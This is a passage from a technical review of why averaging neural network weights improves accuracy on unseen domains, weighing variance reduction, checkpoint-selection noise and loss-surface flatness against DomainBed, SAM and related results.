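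Real merged models follow curves of this shape. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the average loss of $k$ merged models with a floor plus $A/(k+b)$, where $A$ and $b$ are constants. Starting from a linear probe, DiWA scored 67.1% on DomainBed with five runs and 67.6% with 20. If the gain over a single run is proportional to $(M-1)/M$ for $M$ runs, these scores imply 64.4% for a typical single run and 67.7% for 60 runs. The actual score for 60 was 68.0%, and the extra 0.3 points could come from the additional training images those runs used. This is a loose check, since the formula is for squared error and many processes level off similarly.

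### Why variance should grow with distance

Arpit et al. and Ramé et al. both cite experiments by D'Amour et al. in which networks with nearly equal in-domain accuracy behaved very differently on shifted data. DiWA's results on PACS show the same pattern. With a linear-probe start, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation across three data splits of 0.4 points when photographs were the unseen domain and 2.0 points when sketches were. Averaging 20 runs reduced these figures to 0.1 and 0.4, and raised accuracy by 0.9 points on photographs and 4.6 on sketches. The larger gain occurred where single runs were less consistent, although three splits give only a rough estimate of spread and accuracy near 97% has little room to vary.

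To explain the pattern, Ramé and colleagues assume that the network is wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs get similar predictions. A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. It depends on the network's starting weights and stays fixed during training. For training inputs $X$, the variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(x,X)^\top.$$

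If there is one training image and every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula reduces to $1-s^2$, where $s$ is the similarity of the new image to the training image. The variance is 0.19 for $s=0.9$, 0.75 for $s=0.5$ and 1 for an image with nothing in common with the training image. Fitting the training data constrains predictions only for inputs that resemble that data. The formula depends on the inputs but not on their labels, so a change in only the relation between the two does not affect this variance.

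For whole datasets, Ramé and colleagues add the assumption that the $n_S$ training images barely resemble one another and all have the same self-similarity $\lambda_S$. The average variance on the test set is then approximately

$$\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\mathrm{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\beta_T.$$

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the sets of training and test inputs. The quantities $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ depend only on the test images. For a given test set, a more distant training set therefore gives a higher variance, so there is more variance for averaging to remove.

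But domain generalization usually involves the opposite comparison, with one training set and several test sets, so $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ also change. Taken literally, the added assumption makes the effect disappear. If the training photographs barely resemble one another, a new photograph barely resembles them either, so its variance is already near the maximum and a sketch's can't be much higher.

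Ramé and colleagues outline a more realistic version, in which the training images form groups of similar images, but they leave the proof to later work. A new photograph would then resemble one of the groups and have a low variance, while a sketch might resemble none of them. The exact formula supports this intuition for a very wide network. The intuition is less certain to hold for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on PACS, because fine-tuning can change which images the network treats as similar.

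### Why bias should dominate under correlation shift

A large network trained on plenty of data should have little bias on its own training domains. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the correct labeling rules in the training and test domains, and $\bar f_S$ the mean prediction over runs. If in-domain bias is negligible, Ramé and colleagues show that the squared bias on the test domain is approximately

$$\int_{\text{familiar}}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx+\int_{\text{new}}(f_T-\bar f_S)^2\,p_T\,dx.$$

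The first integral measures correlation shift over inputs that also occur in the training domains. Suppose an image has the label 1 in training and 0 at test time. Every well-trained network predicts 1, so their average does too, and the squared bias is 1 for any number of networks. Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging fails on Colored MNIST, where the link between color and label reverses.

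The second integral, which they call support mismatch, weakens the pairing of variance with diversity shift and bias with correlation shift. It covers inputs that never occur in training, which include most of the test images on PACS. If most runs mistake a sketch of a horse for a dog, averaging them preserves the mistake, even though the correct labeling rule has not changed. The quick drawings in DomainNet may be such a case. Averaging 60 runs raised accuracy on them from 13.5% to only 16.5%, so the runs must share most of their errors. Ramé and colleagues suggest that better pretraining could reduce this part of the bias by mapping old and new domains to similar features.

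Correlation shift can also produce variance if different runs rely on different cues. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, give the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training data, grass goes with cows and brown fur with camels. One network relies partly on the background and gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Another relies partly on the fur and gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both networks misclassify the dog, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the highest score goes to the correct class.

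If chance determines which cue a run learns, this improvement is variance reduction under correlation shift. The squared error falls only from 0.72 to 0.54, but the answer goes from wrong to right, so accuracy can improve much more than the decomposition suggests. The prediction that averaging fails under correlation shift is therefore most reliable when every run learns the same misleading cue, such as color in Colored MNIST.

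### Diversity and the number of models

If the variance explanation is right, models that make different errors should gain more from averaging. Ramé and colleagues tested this on the art domain of Office-Home with sets of two to nine models. For each pair in a set, they divided the number of images that only one model got wrong by the number that both got wrong. In sets with a higher ratio, the averaged model exceeded the mean accuracy of its members by more. This relation was steeper for larger sets, as expected from the factor $(M-1)/M$ in front of the covariance. They found similar results on PACS and with a measure that compares internal features instead of errors.

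Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. With squared error, an ensemble's error equals the mean error of its members minus the mean squared difference between their predictions and the ensemble's. So the more the members disagree, the more the ensemble improves on their mean error, on any dataset, shifted or not. The experiment is good evidence that weight averages behave like ensembles, but it doesn't show that variance is the main problem on unseen domains.

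On the same art domain, averaging more runs raised accuracy and lowered its standard deviation, and ten runs seemed to be enough for most of the gain. Runs with different hyperparameters, training images or objectives made more varied errors than checkpoints from one run. Checkpoints from a SAM run made less varied errors than those from an ERM run, which Ramé and colleagues offer as the reason SAM and averaging combine poorly.

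The decomposition remains in use, for example in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025).

### Checkpoints from a single run

The assumption that the models are identically distributed fits DiWA, whose runs draw their hyperparameters from the same ranges, but not SWAD or the simple moving average, where a checkpoint from step 500 has had less training than one from step 4,500. Ramé and colleagues address this by relabeling the checkpoints in random order, which gives each the same distribution and leaves their average unchanged.

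After relabeling, the formula compares the average with a checkpoint drawn at random from the run. Suppose that in every run, the network gives the right class a probability of 0.4 at step 500 and 0.8 at step 4,500. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average prediction is 0.6, and its squared error is 0.16. This is better than a random checkpoint's error on average but much worse than the later checkpoint's, and the "variance" that averaging removes is only the progress made during training. The formula therefore can't guarantee that a moving average will beat the checkpoint that ERM would have kept.

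Ramé and colleagues also concede that the assumption of a small in-domain bias may fail for the moving average, because 100 batches are too few to fit the training data. Yet Arpit and colleagues found that starting the average early usually helped. In a run of 5,000 steps, the weights from steps 100 to 500 make up only about 8% of the average, so their bias may have little effect on it.

### Why one averaged run comes close to twenty

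Checkpoints from one run make similar errors, so by the decomposition, averaging them should help less than averaging separate runs. But when the classifier was randomly initialized, a moving average of one run's checkpoints scored 66.6% on DomainBed and DiWA's average of 20 runs scored 66.8%, compared with 64.6% for ERM.

More recent theory offers a partial explanation by separating the variance within a run from the variance between runs. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, study language models and assume that the loss is quadratic around a minimum $\theta^\star$ with Hessian $H$. The expected excess loss is then

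$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E[\theta]-\theta^\star\big)^\top H\,\big(\mathbb E[\theta]-\theta^\star\big)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(H\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss due to variance, and it includes the curvature. When the loss is flatter, the same spread of weights does less harm, and averaging reduces the spread. In this model, flatness and variance reduction both lower the same term, so they are compatible explanations.

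Huang and colleagues then split the variance term into $V_{\text{intra}}$, from fluctuations within a run, and $V_{\text{inter}}$, from differences between runs that persist throughout training. $K$ checkpoints from one run count as $K_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones, usually fewer than $K$. The last column of the table uses invented values: $V_{\text{intra}}=0.08$, $V_{\text{inter}}=0.02$, $K_{\text{eff}}=10$ and $N=20$ runs.

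| Models in the average | Remaining variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | $V_{\text{intra}}+V_{\text{inter}}$ | 0.100 |
| Several checkpoints from one run | $V_{\text{intra}}/K_{\text{eff}}+V_{\text{inter}}$ | 0.028 |
| One checkpoint from each of $N$ runs | $(V_{\text{intra}}+V_{\text{inter}})/N$ | 0.005 |
| Several checkpoints from each of $N$ runs | $V_{\text{intra}}/(NK_{\text{eff}})+V_{\text{inter}}/N$ | 0.001 |

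If most of the variance arises within runs, averaging the checkpoints of a single run removes most of it, and averaging over 19 more runs can remove little more. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026), a paper on click-prediction networks, splits the variance in a similar way and notes that if runs and checkpoints share some variation, then after averaging over one, averaging over the other removes less. This fits the results of Arpit and colleagues, whose ensemble of moving averages gained less than the sum of the gains from ensembling alone and moving averages alone.

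Their results also show that some variance between runs remains, since an ensemble of six moving averages scored 1.5 points higher than one moving average. Twenty runs should therefore have beaten one by more than 0.2 points. DiWA led the moving average by 0.7 to 0.9 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, but its overall lead was small because it trailed by 1.0 on Terra Incognita and 0.3 on DomainNet. Ramé and colleagues attribute those two deficits to some bad runs. An ensemble of 20 runs, trained in the same way, scored 2.1 points above DiWA on Terra Incognita and 1.3 above it on DomainNet, so bad runs apparently harm a weight average more than an ensemble. The near tie thus seems to reflect both a real benefit from separate runs and a failure of locality on two datasets.

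In language models, Huang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for separate runs. They continued training one pretrained model in several runs with different data orders or hyperparameters. Averaging six checkpoints from each of two runs beat averaging 12 from either run alone, when the number of candidate checkpoints was the same. Pairs of runs that had moved in more similar directions gained less from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80. But the gains were small. The best single-run average scored 68.55 on their benchmarks, while averages over three runs scored 68.72 with the same total training and 68.96 with three times as much. These tests involved no deliberate domain shift, so they don't show how much runs would differ on an unseen domain.

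Scores peaked at about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total and fell as more were added. Past the peak, an average over four runs could score lower than the best average over two. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to bias, because a longer list includes weaker checkpoints.

### When weight averages and ensembles differ

A weight average and an ensemble of the same models have the same bias, variance and covariance terms, so variance reduction can't explain why weight averages sometimes do better than ensembles, as they did on the art domains and as model soups did on shifted versions of ImageNet. Any difference must come from the locality term, and the decomposition doesn't give its size or sign.

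*There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) reports an early example from training with partly unlabeled data. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints from the same run raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and averaging their predictions raised it by 0.9. The paper suggests that the ensemble gained less because checkpoints from one run are not independent. But if weight averaging works by imitating an ensemble, this dependence should limit it just as much. The 0.3-point gap is also only slightly larger than the 0.2-point error margin on each figure.

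Lin and colleagues say that their theory of diverse features gives the first explanation of why weight averages win under shift. In their model, a network selects features with $\Phi$ and then applies a linear classifier $w$. Averaging the weights of two such networks also combines each network's classifier with the other's features, which an ensemble never does. The output of the weight average minus that of the ensemble is

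$$-\tfrac14(w_1-w_2)^\top x\,(\Phi_1-\Phi_2).$$

This term is a product of two differences, so it belongs to the second-order part that the variance argument leaves out. It can help or hurt, depending on the features. Lee and Ngo wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear why a plain average of weights works so well as an ensemble.

The locality term can also outweigh all the other terms. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) averaged the weights of ensemble members and generally got a worse model than a single network.

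## The case that averaging removes checkpoint-selection noise

The usual DomainBed rule keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy on validation images from the training domains. This works well only if accuracy on the unseen domain rises and falls with validation accuracy, and within a single ERM run it often doesn't. Arpit and colleagues plotted both for Terra Incognita with one camera location held out. In-domain accuracy stayed fairly steady while out-of-domain accuracy varied widely, so the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy could fall at a peak or a dip in out-of-domain accuracy.

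Averaging might help simply by smoothing out these swings. The averaged weights change little between neighboring steps, so the averaged model's accuracy on the unseen domain should also change slowly, and choosing a slightly wrong checkpoint should reduce accuracy less. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training for ten different lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. If selection worked, longer training would do little harm, because the rule could always pick an earlier checkpoint. As the runs got longer, the selected checkpoint's accuracy on the unseen location was unstable without averaging but steadier with the simple moving average (SMA).

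Language models show similar swings during pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that task scores often fluctuate between checkpoints and tests averaging or ensembling 2 to 20 neighboring checkpoints as a remedy. *MaP* (2025) merges recent checkpoints only for evaluation, because the model may be in a temporarily poor state at any single checkpoint.

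### Spearman rank correlation

Selection depends only on the order in which validation accuracy ranks the checkpoints, so Arpit and colleagues measured its reliability with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ checkpoints without ties, let $d_i$ be the difference between checkpoint $i$'s rank on validation accuracy and its rank on test accuracy. Then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

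The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented run with five checkpoints:

| Step | Validation accuracy (rank) | Test accuracy (rank) | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.8 (5) | 45 (4) | 1 |
| 2,000 | 95.1 (4) | 51 (1) | 9 |
| 3,000 | 95.3 (3) | 43 (5) | 4 |
| 4,000 | 95.6 (1) | 46 (3) | 4 |
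| 5,000 | 95.4 (2) | 49 (2) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho = 1-108/120 = 0.1$. Validation accuracy varies by less than a point, while test accuracy varies by eight points. The usual rule keeps the checkpoint from step 4,000, which scores 46% on the unseen domain, five points below the best checkpoint and slightly below the five-checkpoint mean of 46.8%.

### Correlations within a run

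Arpit and colleagues computed this correlation along each run, with and without the SMA, and did the same for ensembles of six models. The table gives their results on Terra Incognita.

| Held-out location | Single model | Single SMA | Ensemble | Ensemble of SMAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

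For single models, averaging raised the correlation at all four locations. For ensembles, it raised the correlation at every location except L43, where it fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That drop may be chance, because each ensemble correlation comes from a single curve with about 16 measurements, one every 300 steps. Even if these were independent, the correlation would have a standard error of roughly 0.26.

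Across the five datasets, the SMA raised the correlation for single models on 19 of the 22 held-out domains. The exceptions are Caltech101 and LabelMe in VLCS, and photographs in PACS, where the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38. It may have turned negative because the network was pretrained on photographs and slowly gets worse at them as it fits paintings, cartoons and sketches. Averaging would remove the noise around that trend, leaving validation accuracy negatively correlated with accuracy on photographs.

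Trends can also make selection look more reliable than it is. If validation and test accuracy both climb steadily through a run, their rank correlation is high even if validation accuracy can't be used to rank the few good checkpoints near the end. Liu and colleagues trained 540 networks on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, saved 51 checkpoints from each, and kept only those within half a percentage point of the run's best validation accuracy. Among these, the mean correlation between validation and test accuracy was 0.14 on PACS, −0.05 on Office-Home and 0.07 on Terra Incognita. On Office-Home, half a point is only about 12 validation images, so unsurprisingly such small differences are almost no guide to accuracy on a new domain. The checkpoints were unaveraged, and Arpit and colleagues did not report the same figure for the SMA.

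### Choosing between separate runs

Averaging within a run does not make it easier to choose between runs. Arpit and colleagues also ranked separately trained models at each training step on PACS and Terra Incognita. Validation accuracy poorly predicted which model would do best on the unseen domain, for both ordinary models and moving averages.

More elaborate selection rules have not clearly solved this problem. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to choose hyperparameters by imitating the shift to a new domain. For each test domain, the rule starts with 64 settings and keeps the 16 with the best ordinary validation accuracy. It then leaves out each training domain in turn, as DomainBed's leave-one-out rule does, but scores each setting by its mean accuracy on the left-out domains minus the standard deviation, and picks the highest score. A setting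 with accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40% scores 41.8, so it loses to one with accuracies of 48%, 47% and 46%, which scores 46.2.

Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home and finalized it before testing it on Terra Incognita and on SVIRO, a set of car-interior images with ten domains. It scored 0.1 points higher than ordinary validation on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, but did worse on nine of the 14 test domains. Results varied by domain, with a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location and a loss of 4.3 in one car.

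Liu and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a checkpoint can succeed in every case without target data. Suppose two checkpoints label some image differently. One possible new domain consists only of that image with the first checkpoint's label, and another consists of the same image with the second's. The training domains are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them isn't guaranteed to choose correctly in both. The proof allows very strange domains, so a rule could still work well on realistic shifts.

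Ensembles and DiWA remove the need to choose between runs by using all of them. That doesn't explain the ensemble's 2.8-point gain over ERM in the experiments by Arpit and colleagues. Their ERM score is the mean over all the runs, which is the expected score of a run picked at random, so the ensemble did better than random selection would on average.

### Is SWAD free of model selection?

Cha and colleagues make a similar argument for SWAD. On PACS, ERM's validation accuracy peaked in fewer than six passes over the data, or about 500 of 5,000 steps, and then fluctuated. They conclude that ERM's final performance depends heavily on the choice of checkpoint and call SWAD "model selection-free". They attribute ERM's sensitivity to selection to its solutions lying at the edge of a flat region, so they treat this argument as compatible with the flatness explanation.

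SWAD avoids choosing a single checkpoint, but it still uses validation data to set its averaging window. Cha and colleagues also tested other ways to choose the window. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent.

| Steps in the average | PACS | VLCS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1,000 of 5,000 | 86.6 | 76.9 | 81.7 |
| SWAD's start to the end of the run | 87.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| Window with the best validation accuracy | 86.2 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
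| SWAD's start and end | 87.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |

Averaging over a window chosen by validation accuracy scored 0.6 points below SWAD, although the two had nearly the same in-domain accuracy, 91.7% and 91.9%. Cha and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, since a search over many windows can find one that happens to suit the validation images. On PACS, the differences between windows are small, and all four averages beat ERM's 85.3%. On VLCS, the fixed window at the end of the run scored two points below SWAD. SWAD is therefore less sensitive to selection than ERM, but selection still affects it.

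### Choosing the checkpoint on the target domain

To find out how much selection matters, an experimenter can break the rules and use the target domain to find the best single checkpoint in a run. Let $A_{\text{val}}$ be the out-of-domain accuracy of the checkpoint chosen by validation, $A_{\text{best}}$ that of the best checkpoint, and $A_{\text{avg}}$ that of the averaged model. The gain from averaging is

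$$A_{\text{avg}}-A_{\text{val}}=(A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{val}})+(A_{\text{avg}}-A_{\text{best}}).$$

The gap between the chosen checkpoint and the best one is the most that perfect selection could add, and the gap between the best checkpoint and the averaged model is what averaging adds beyond any single checkpoint. In a hypothetical run, validation chose a checkpoint that scored 46%, while the best scored 51%. If the averaged model scored 53%, at least two of its seven points of gain would have to come from its being better than any checkpoint in the run. If it scored 50%, perfect selection could have matched it, but that would not prove that averaging works by improving selection, because a model that scores 50% at every step is also better than a typical checkpoint from this run.

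The best checkpoint's score is biased upward because the experimenter selects the checkpoint using the same images used to score it. If 50 checkpoints each had a true accuracy of 60% and were each tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the highest score would be about 63.5%. The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints share a test set, because they tend to classify the same images correctly. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the target images and measuring its accuracy on the other half would remove this bias. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing human activities from sensor data, also reports results with target-domain selection, but notes that information leaked from the target domain makes them optimistic.

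Napoli and Borin measured the first difference on a large scale in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). They trained models to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, then tested them on data from a new dataset or body position. The table shows percentage-point gains over ERM for configurations that changed the starting weights, architecture and training objective together.

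| Test | Checkpoint chosen by validation | Best checkpoint on the target |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| New body position | 2.0 | 7.6 |

Validation thus achieved 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new body positions. The remaining 2.0 points on new datasets are close to the SMA's 2.5-point gain on DomainBed, and the remaining 5.6 points on new body positions exceed it, so selection could in principle account for a gain of that size. But these results come from sensor data and different networks, and Napoli and Borin did not compare the best checkpoint with an average of the same run's weights.

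### How much of the gain is a better model?

In their DomainBed plots, Arpit and colleagues mark the best accuracy reached in any run, but their tables don't compare it with the averaged model's accuracy. The gain from averaging therefore can't be divided exactly between less checkpoint-selection noise and a better model. Several other results suggest that much of it comes from a better model.

Smoothing alone can't raise the expected score. If validation accuracy carried no information about the new domain, the chosen checkpoint would on average be as good as a random one. Smoothing the curve of new-domain accuracy over training, without raising its average, would then make the chosen checkpoint's accuracy vary less but leave the mean unchanged. For the mean to rise, either the curve has to be higher or selection has to pick better checkpoints, and smoothing leaves fewer unusually good ones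 to pick.

Liu and colleagues' results on PACS fit this reasoning. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy scored 80.7% on the unseen domain, while a random checkpoint with validation accuracy within half a point of the best scored 80.4%. Choosing among good checkpoints by validation accuracy was therefore little better than choosing at random. Selecting by accuracy on left-out training domains instead also made little difference, changing ERM's test accuracy on Office-Home and Terra Incognita by less than 0.1 points.

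In a separate rerun on Office-Home, a checkpoint-selection rule that also considered how well confidence matched accuracy gained only 0.1 points over the usual rule. Sparse SWAD gained 1.8 points, perhaps partly because of its fresh batch normalization statistics. The comparison covers only methods that work without target data, so it doesn't show how good the best checkpoint was.

If better selection were the main cause of the SMA's gains, those gains should be largest where the SMA most improves the ranking of checkpoints. The correlations below are averages over the held-out domains in the experiments by Arpit and colleagues.

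| Dataset | Correlation, ERM | Correlation, SMA | Accuracy gain from the SMA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| VLCS | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Office-Home | 0.35 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.17 | 0.73 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 1.00 | 2.4 |

The gain from averaging only loosely matches the rise in correlation. Terra Incognita has the largest rise in correlation but only the fourth-largest gain. On DomainNet, validation accuracy already ranked ERM's checkpoints well, but averaging added 2.4 points. PACS gained 3.1 points with little change in correlation.

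Results on the four domains of Office-Home conflict. For ERM, the correlation was 0.05 on art, 0.33 on clip art, 0.41 on photographs and 0.61 on product shots, so art should gain most from better selection. It does when the SMA is compared with the published ERM scores, with gains of 5.4, 4.7, 3.4 and 2.8 points in the same order. But when Ramé and colleagues ran both methods themselves, the SMA raised the dataset's average from 67.4% to 70.3%, and art gained least, about two points. The pattern in the first comparison may therefore come from differences between the studies.

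The strongest evidence that averaging produces a better model is SMA's 6.5-point gain on Office-Home in the test without domain shift. Validation and test images came from the same distribution, so validation accuracy should have been a good guide to test accuracy. With about 1,560 validation images, the standard error was about one point, too small for selection mistakes to explain most of the gain. Selection may still contribute more on unseen domains, where validation is less reliable.

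Averaging can also outperform every checkpoint it includes, as Izmailov and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Their high, constant learning rate left each checkpoint performing well below its potential, so the margin on DomainBed is probably much smaller. Liu and colleagues saved the checkpoints from their Office-Home runs and averaged some of them. Testing every checkpoint on the unseen domain and comparing the best with the average would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding a poor checkpoint choice and how much from improving on the best checkpoint, without any further training.

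## Does flatness predict out-of-domain accuracy?

Weight averages tend to be flatter than single ERM models and more accurate on unseen domains. If flatness causes the higher accuracy, other ways of making a model flatter should help about as much. If averaging works by reducing variance, flatness from another source need not help. SAM provides a test because it lowers sharpness without averaging.

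### SAM and averaging at similar flatness

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Office-Home with art as the unseen domain, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. On both the training domains and art, SAM's models were about as flat as those from the simple moving average (SMA), or flatter. Combining the two methods gave even flatter models. Yet the SMA of an ordinary ERM run was more accurate on art than either SAM or the combination.

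They also averaged the weights of separate runs. The table gives accuracy on art in percent.

| Model | ERM runs | SAM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Average of 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Average of 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM slightly improved single models, though by less than the margin of error, and slightly worsened the averaged models. If flatness were the main cause of the gains, averaging the flatter models should have given better results. However, the differences are small and come from a single held-out domain.

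### Adding SWAD to SAM and DGSAM

The results on all five DomainBed datasets come from the tables of Cha and colleagues, except those for DGSAM, which come from the tables of Song and colleagues. DGSAM is the variant that lowers sharpness in each domain separately.

| Training method | Without SWAD (%) | With SWAD (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 66.9 | 3.6 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 67.3 | 2.8 |
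| SAM | 64.5 | 65.5 | 1.0 |
| DGSAM | 67.2 | 67.8 | 0.6 |

SAM and SWAD each beat ERM, but combining them scores 1.4 points below SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues conjecture that SAM restricts how much the weights vary during training, which leaves SWAD less variety to average. This is close to the variance explanation, although Cha and colleagues are the main proponents of flatness. Ramé and colleagues found less varied errors along SAM runs, which supports the conjecture for SWAD but is weaker evidence about averages of separate runs.

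The 1.4-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Two thirds of it comes from Terra Incognita, where SAM with SWAD scored 45.3% and ERM with SWAD scored 50.0%. SAM was also worse than ERM on that dataset without averaging. On the other four datasets, the gap averages 0.6 points. Cha and colleagues also tuned SAM's hyperparameters when they tested it alone but used default values when they added SWAD. They did the same with CORAL, which still gained 2.8 points from SWAD, but default values may hurt SAM more because its results depend strongly on the radius $\rho$.

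DGSAM with SWAD scored higher than either method alone, so averaging can still help when training already searches for flat minima. Song and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. But SWAD added only 0.6 points to DGSAM, and on VLCS it lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 80.9%. Most of the benefit that averaging brings to ERM therefore seems to overlap with the benefit of DGSAM. Flatness could explain this, since a model that is already flat has less to gain from further flattening. The variance explanation would also fit if DGSAM's checkpoints vary as little as SAM's, but Song and colleagues did not measure this.

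### The same combination on ordinary test data

SAM and averaging work together better when there is no domain shift. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) measured sharpness by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarizes Python code. On both tasks, SAM found flatter minima than SWA, and averaging the checkpoints of a SAM run gave the flattest and most accurate models. On CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue after ordinary training was about 5.75 times that of the averaged SAM model.

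The loss between the trained models suggests why averaging helped. SAM's solution lay in a different low-loss region from the ordinary one, but near a steep side of that region. Moving the weights a short distance from SAM's solution toward the ordinary one led to about twice the loss of moving them equally far in the opposite direction. Averaging brought the weights closer to the middle of the region, much as it does for ERM.

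Kaddour and colleagues left out domain generalization because Cha and colleagues had already compared SWA and SAM in that setting. The two studies suggest that SAM and averaging combine well on familiar data and poorly on unseen domains. The variance explanation predicts this pattern, because losing variety reduces accuracy more when variance is large. But Kaddour and colleagues' networks also differ from DomainBed's, which start from a pretrained ResNet-50 and train only briefly.

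On the code task, SWA outperformed ordinary training even though it barely changed the largest eigenvalue, so averaging can help without lowering the worst-case curvature. The ranking of SAM and SWA by flatness also depends on the study. SAM was flatter on the code task, as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but SWA was flatter on PACS, where Cha and colleagues moved the weights in random directions. SAM's objective concerns the worst direction, so SAM may do better on measures of that direction than on averages over all directions.

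### Flatness that changes while the model does not

Many measures of flatness also change when a network's weights are rescaled in a way that leaves its predictions the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying the weights into such a layer by $\alpha>0$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$ doesn't affect any prediction, but it divides the curvature by $\alpha^2$ for the first set of weights and multiplies it by $\alpha^2$ for the second.

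A network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ computes the same function at $a=b=1$ as at $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. With the loss $(ab-1)^2$, however, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling the weights in this way can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian. Another definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. They show that this volume is infinite at every minimum that doesn't set a whole layer to zero, so it can't distinguish good minima from bad ones.

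Their result shows that flatness in the ordinary sense can't by itself cause accuracy, since one can change flatness at will without changing accuracy. It doesn't show that training ever produces such lopsided networks.

Adaptive sharpness removes the problem by making each weight's perturbation proportional to its size. For a radius $\rho$, the worst-case version is

$$\max_{\|\delta/|w|\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta)-L(w),$$

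where the division applies to each weight separately. Raising both weights in the example by 10% gives $1.1\times1.1=1.21$ in the balanced network and $11\times0.11=1.21$ in the lopsided one. The loss is 0.044 in both cases. With equal absolute moves the two networks differ greatly. Adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the loss by 0.01 in the balanced network and by 1 in the lopsided one.

### Adaptive sharpness in 178 models

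*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) uses adaptive sharpness to test two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates closely with test error. The weak one is that the flattest models generalize well, even if some sharp ones do too. The paper measures correlation with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that have the same order by sharpness as by test error, minus the share that have opposite orders. For example, four models form six pairs, and if five of those pairs have the same order and one has the opposite order, $\tau$ is $5/6-1/6=0.67$.

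They tested three groups of transformers:

- **72 CLIP models from the soups experiment.** Sharpness did not identify the most accurate models on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, flatter models consistently had higher error.
- **56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet.** Their ImageNet errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative, both on ImageNet and under shift. Among models with the same dropout settings, stronger weight decay fairly consistently lowered error under shift, but sharpness did not reflect this.
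- **50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.** The copies differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same in-domain accuracy. On one part of HANS, a test set where shared words are a misleading cue, error ranged from 45% to 95%. No correlation between sharpness and error exceeded 0.04.

Neither hypothesis held in any of the three groups. With 50 BERT models, the standard error of $\tau$ is about 0.1, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. HANS also resembles a correlation shift more than the diversity shift found in most of DomainBed.

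Andriushchenko and colleagues compared individually trained models, so their results don't directly explain why weight averages are accurate. Soups of the same CLIP models did well under distribution shift, and measuring their sharpness would test Cha and colleagues' explanation more directly.

### The learning rate as a confounder

Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter models, but they also change a fine-tuned model in other ways, so the CLIP result doesn't mean that flatness itself harms out-of-domain accuracy.

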